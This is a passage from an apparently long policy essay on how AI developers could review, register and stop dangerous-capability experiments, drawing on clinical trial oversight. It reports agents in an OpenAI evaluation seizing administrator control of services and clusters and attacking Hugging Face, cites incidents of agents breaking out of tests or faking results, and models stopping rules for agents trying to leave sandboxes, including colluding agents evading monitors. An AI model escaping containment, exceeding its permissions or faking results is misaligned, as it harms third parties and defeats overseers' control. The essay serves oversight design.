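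METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, and every redacted safety report should give readers at least this information.

Anthropic's August Risk Report is a subtler case, because its public version matched the company's central estimate but left out the uncertainty around it. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. That uncertainty mattered because METR concluded,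 in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Other reviews were published almost in full. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their work but removed nothing. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. Three documents are too few to establish a pattern, but the heavy redactions were in the one about how fast a company can improve its models, the subject of most interest to its rivals.

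Anthropic's reason could still be sincere, because dangerous capabilities might arrive sooner everywhere if rivals copied its methods, and that is a risk to bystanders. But the same redactions protect the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the risk of helping malicious actors and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing everything. A reviewer should require the developer to label each redaction as either safety-related or commercial, and to give an evaluator enough access to dispute the label. Commercial harm to the developer may justify some secrecy, but it shouldn't be weighed as a risk to bystanders.

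### The price of secrecy

Withholding a component has drawbacks that reviewers should weigh as carefully as the risk of misuse. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives several reasons for publishing both a safety judgement and the evidence behind it. Publication lets scientists outside the companies help set standards, and these scientists stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain much less than the companies from speed. It also helps readers tell whether an evaluator is competent or just friendly to the company. Finally, companies learn one another's safety methods mostly from public documents, because sharing them privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult.

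Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't demand that evaluators publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, and she thought careful readers could still interpret the findings about as well as she could. A redacted paper should meet that standard, giving readers enough detail to disagree with its conclusion for reasons of their own, even if they can't repeat the experiment.

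Her point about competitors also counts against publishing in detail, since a rival that can learn from a document how to monitor its models may also learn how to train them. Component analysis can address this only when the safety information can be separated from the training information. A monitoring method can usually be described separately, but evidence about how fast research is accelerating may consist almost entirely of facts about training.

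Secrecy can also lead other developers to repeat dangerous experiments. Suppose four developers would each repeat an unpublished experiment, with an expected harm of 3 units each time, and that publishing the finding would persuade half of them not to. Publication then prevents 6 units of harm. If misuse of the headline finding would cause 1 unit of harm and misuse of the full data 8, the developer should publish the finding and withhold the data. But rivals may not trust a finding they can't check. If each has only a one in ten chance of being persuaded, publication prevents an expected 1.2 units. Showing the four developers the data under a confidentiality agreement might restore most of the benefit, provided that none of them leaks it.

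Medicine has long experience with companies choosing which of their own results to release. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what had appeared in journals. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the regulator considered positive. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were unpublished and 11 had appeared in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when only about half had.

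Regulators and journals responded to such problems by requiring researchers to register trials before they start, so that outsiders can notice when a result never appears. AI developers could register dangerous-capability evaluations the same way without revealing anything hazardous. A public entry would need only the date, the general subject, the model, and later a sentence on the outcome. Before running the test, the developer would also record which components it plans to publish and what kind of result would change that plan. It could still withhold the data, but would find it harder to present an embarrassing result as a hazardous one.

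## Who should approve an experiment, and who can stop it?

A promise to register a test or act on its result does little good if the people who want to run the test can waive the promise. Medicine handles this by giving some decisions to people outside the research team. AI developers have begun to do something similar, mostly since July 2026, but the people who decide are still nearly always company staff.

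### What makes clinical review binding

Under the Common Rule, researchers can't enrol anyone until an institutional review board (IRB) has approved their study. The board can require changes or reject the study. A board member with a conflicting interest may answer the board's questions but may not take part in the review. The institution's leaders can block a study the board has approved, but they can't approve one it has rejected. The board can also suspend a study later if researchers break the board's conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

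The clearest difference between review and advice is the one-way veto. If the board rejects a lucrative trial, the hospital director can ask the researchers to redesign it but can't overrule the board. Review boards still aren't fully independent, because hospitals usually appoint the members of their own boards, and commercial boards earn fees from the companies whose studies they review.

An IRB sees little of a trial once it is under way, so many large trials also have a data monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. In a blinded trial, they may be the only people who know how each treatment group is doing. Formally, the board only advises the sponsor, but a sponsor finds it hard to ignore advice based on a rule it accepted before the trial began.

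In 2002, the monitoring board of the Women's Health Initiative recommended ending a trial of combined hormone therapy in 16,608 women. Breast cancer results had crossed a limit set in advance, and an overall index suggested that the treatment was doing more harm than good. The trial stopped after an average follow-up of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5.

Statisticians fix such limits beforehand because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If analysts check the data five times and use the usual 5% threshold each time, a treatment that does nothing has about a 14% chance of appearing to make a difference at least once. Many rules therefore require very strong evidence at the early checks and less at the last one.

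### A stopping rule for an AI evaluation

An AI developer could write a similar rule. In an invented example, a company plans to run 10,000 agents in ten batches of 1,000. Reviewers approve the plan on the assumption that no more than one agent in 1,000 will try to leave its sandbox. The company agrees to pause if monitors catch four or more agents trying to leave in any batch.

| True rate of attempts | Chance of a pause after one batch | The same, if monitors miss half the attempts |
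|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 74% | 24% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 99% | 74% |

If the reviewers' assumption is right, the rule has about a 17% chance of causing at least one needless pause over the ten batches. That would be troubling in a drug trial, where stopping early can leave doctors without an answer for years. An AI evaluation can usually resume within days, so a developer can accept a more sensitive rule than a drug company can.

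The last column shows how much the rule depends on monitoring. A developer that monitors badly will see fewer reasons to stop. The calculation also treats the agents as independent, but OpenAI's were not. If agents cooperate, the count could jump from zero to hundreds within a batch, so the first batches should be much smaller than 1,000.

The limit on actual escapes should be stricter than the limit on attempts, and the obvious choice is one. The rule should also name the person who pauses the run and state what someone must establish before it restarts. An engineer can then halt an expensive run without having to persuade the people who planned it.

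### How well do review boards perform?

IRBs' powers are worth copying, but their record is a reason not to assume that their judgement is reliable. In a 2006 paper, Lee Green and colleagues described submitting one low-risk observational study to 43 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required full board review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days.

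Boards can also approve studies they should reject. In the late 2000s, the US Government Accountability Office invented a medical device company and sent three commercial boards a plan to test a surgical gel that didn't exist. Two rejected it and one approved it. In 2023 the same office reported that OHRP did routine inspections of only three or four of roughly 2,300 IRBs each year.

Review may protect people even if it is inconsistent, and some of the inconsistency may reflect local conditions. But Lura Abbott and Christine Grady, who reviewed 43 empirical studies of IRBs in 2011, found none that had measured how well the boards protect participants. Boards may also prevent harm in a way that would be hard to measure, because researchers don't propose studies they expect a board to refuse. Still, the lack of evidence should make anyone cautious about promising that a similar board would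 make AI experiments safe.

American regulators have responded to the inconsistency by requiring most federally funded studies that run at several US sites to use a single IRB. AI companies could likewise share a board. It would see many more experiments and near misses than any one company's committee, but its mistakes would affect more companies.

### How OpenAI decided to continue, restart and stop

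OpenAI's handling of its July 2026 evaluation shows what can happen when staff have to make these decisions without a rule. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| June 27 | On-call staff investigate a security alert and advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders open a security incident and take the compromised service offline |
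| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume |
| July 19 | Staff begin stopping the evaluation after another alert |
| July 23 | Staff report shutting down all work with the family of research models involved, though they find one more copy on July 29 |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had put on hold |

The responders traced the June 27 alert to the evaluation and found that agents were using a shared service in a way nobody had intended. They apparently still saw too little reason to stop the evaluation. Under a rule written in advance, they would only have had to decide whether the agents had done anything outside the approved plan.

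The July 7 decision to restart seems worse, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. Its staff had repaired the weaknesses they knew about, but the repairs didn't explain why agents had exploited those weaknesses or show that they wouldn't look for others. The published account mentions no separate approval for the restart. After a serious unexpected harm in a clinical study, an IRB can withhold permission to resume until the researchers have explained what went wrong.

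On July 19, about five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. In that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company's new procedure should be much faster. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

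Somebody now has to make the case for continuing, whereas in June somebody had to make the case for stopping. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, though, and it isn't clear that the June alert would have qualified. It also relies on people who may be asleep or reluctant to halt a colleague's work. OpenAI says it is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. Its eventual goal, according to its summary of the incident, is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

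The later pauses show that the company can stop when it chooses to. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and decided workload by workload which other research could resume. It waited for new safety and security requirements before restarting a large run on August 28, and it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Pausing one evaluation in June would almost certainly have cost less than the investigation, for which experts told her that computing alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

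OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. At present, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and a board committee provides oversight. But under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. In clinical research, an institution's officials can't overrule its IRB's refusal. A comparable rule for OpenAI would let its executives cancel an experiment that the group had accepted but not run one that it had refused.

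### Anthropic's delays and the outside evaluators

Anthropic reviewed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before giving its own staff access. Internal use began on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic was right to do the review before internal use, since staff often have a model for weeks or months before the public does. But a day is too short to reveal behaviour that appears only after a model has worked on something for several days. The review also governed use of the model, although the review's tests could themselves be dangerous.

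In November Anthropic announced longer waits. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the company had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. A fixed wait gives reviewers time to find problems before staff come to depend on the model, but it is a stopping rule only if Anthropic also decides which findings would extend it.

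Anthropic imposed these delays on itself and can lift them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected to an earlier essay by Amodei on these grounds, asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The delays may still be sincere, but a decision to continue would be more credible if someone without shares in the company had to agree to it.

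Outside evaluators are the most likely candidates, but they often see too little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that Apollo, an AI testing organisation, and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators can often only send a model questions and read its answers. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

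- **AL1** is this basic access with minimal information about the model, which might be enough for a minor update.
- **AL2** adds limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3** gives full access, including the ability to train the model further, along with comprehensive information. It might suit a model that is far more capable than its predecessors, or a case in which the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation.

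More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability. By the same reasoning, a panel approving a risky experiment would need something close to AL3 information, though it wouldn't need to operate the model.

After the Hugging Face attack, investigators from METR and Redwood had much better access. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But OpenAI set the period they were to examine, which ended on July 13, so their assignment did not cover how OpenAI detected and stopped its agents the following week. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the period began on July 7, while Redwood says June 26.)

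METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Anthropic has gone further by inviting evaluators to work inside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes their access as "employee-like" and wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. Unlike an investigator who arrives afterwards, they could see plans for a dangerous experiment before it starts, but their access gives them no power to refuse permission. They would resemble a data monitoring board more closely if Anthropic agreed to a stopping rule with them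 in advance and promised to publish its reasons whenever it overrode their advice.

### Reviewing risks to society

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, the programme that Hurley cited, shows how an institution can review harms that an IRB leaves out. Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues described it in 2021, after it had handled 41 proposals for AI research grants in a year. Applicants wrote a short statement about the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines read the statement and either accepted it or asked for changes. The university's AI institute released no money until the review was complete.

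The panel asked for further discussion or changes on all six of the large grants and ten of the 35 small ones. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers who replied felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The survey results are encouraging for a process that ran alongside an ordinary grant competition, but they rest on the researchers' own impressions, and the panel eventually supported every project. The pilot therefore shows that academics will accept early advice when it comes with a condition, but it provides little evidence about whether a panel could enforce a refusal.

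Stanford made grant money conditional on review. An AI company could do the same with computing time, which its researchers depend on. Staff would find this requirement harder to forget than a form, because an experiment couldn't start until the review was done.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, found in its 2022 report *Looking before we leap* that many British university committees lacked the resources, expertise and training to review AI research. Committees also struggled with harms that emerge during a project, since they usually review it once, at the start. Corporate committees disclosed little about how they worked, so outsiders could hardly tell whether they had any effect.

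A single review at the start works especially poorly for a dangerous capability experiment, because researchers may learn halfway through that the model is much more capable than they assumed. The company would then need to return to its reviewers, and a stopping rule can specify at what point.

### Do state laws reach internal experiments?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to these experiments only indirectly. So does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and whose text Delaney and colleagues describe as substantially identical. Both laws require developers to publish a framework for how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

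Neither law appears to require anyone's permission for an experiment. Developers should review whether their safeguards are adequate when they decide to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but a dangerous-capability evaluation often comes before that decision. The threshold for harm is also high. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could break into several companies' systems during an experiment without causing nearly that much harm.

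The laws require developers to follow the frameworks they publish but set no minimum standard for the contents. A company that wrote prior review of experiments into its framework would therefore make a voluntary promise legally binding. This helps a company that wants its promise to be credible, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise promising very little.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. If a company has its own rules for experiments, an auditor might discover that it ignored them. But an annual audit reviews past decisions and can't stop a run that is about to start. None of the three states has given an outside body the role that an independent review body has under federal rules for borderline pathogen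 research.

### The case against prior review

The most obvious objection to review is delay. Companies release new models every few months, and a review as long as some of those for the Veterans Affairs study would end after the model had been replaced. Delay can also be dangerous. If staff are already using a model widely while its evaluation waits for approval, the company is taking a risk it doesn't know about. A hold on the evaluation should therefore come with limits on the model's use. To save time, reviewers could approve a standard sealed set-up once and separately examine only the experiments that depart from it. OpenAI reduced the damage from its pause by moving safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first.

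Leaks are a more serious problem for outside reviewers than for an IRB. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with deep access could misuse a model that has no safeguards, or unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another. They suggest precautions from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them. These precautions take staff time, but they are much easier to arrange for a panel that reads plans than for one that tests models.

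Expertise may be the tightest limit on who can review these experiments. The people who understand frontier evaluations mostly work for the developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access. One organization, METR, has reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment, investigated the Hugging Face attack and assessed Anthropic's research. The Common Rule offers a partial solution by letting experts with conflicts of interest answer questions but not vote. The voting members could include security engineers, biosafety officers and statisticians from outside the industry. They could ask why a test needs internet access even if they don't know how to build a model.

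Committees can also block work that would have made people safer. In 2007 OHRP ruled that a programme to prevent catheter infections in Michigan hospitals, partly by having doctors follow a checklist, should have had fuller ethics review. Infections had fallen by about two-thirds, yet Johns Hopkins University suspended its part of the work until OHRP relented in early 2008. Reviewers have an incentive to make this mistake, because people blame them for accidents they allowed but seldom for discoveries they prevented. In AI safety research, the proposals that sound worst, such as training a model to deceive, can be among the most useful and may pose little danger if the model is small.

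This objection is strong enough to rule out a committee that must approve every experiment. It is much weaker against one that reviews only experiments posing more than minimal risk to bystanders, must answer within a few days and must give written reasons for a refusal. After a refusal, researchers could change the design or appeal to a second committee, but not to the executive who wants the result. Stopping a run should be easier than starting it. Any member of the monitoring staff should be able to pause an experiment without the committee's agreement, and only the committee should be able to restart one that has crossed its stopping limit.
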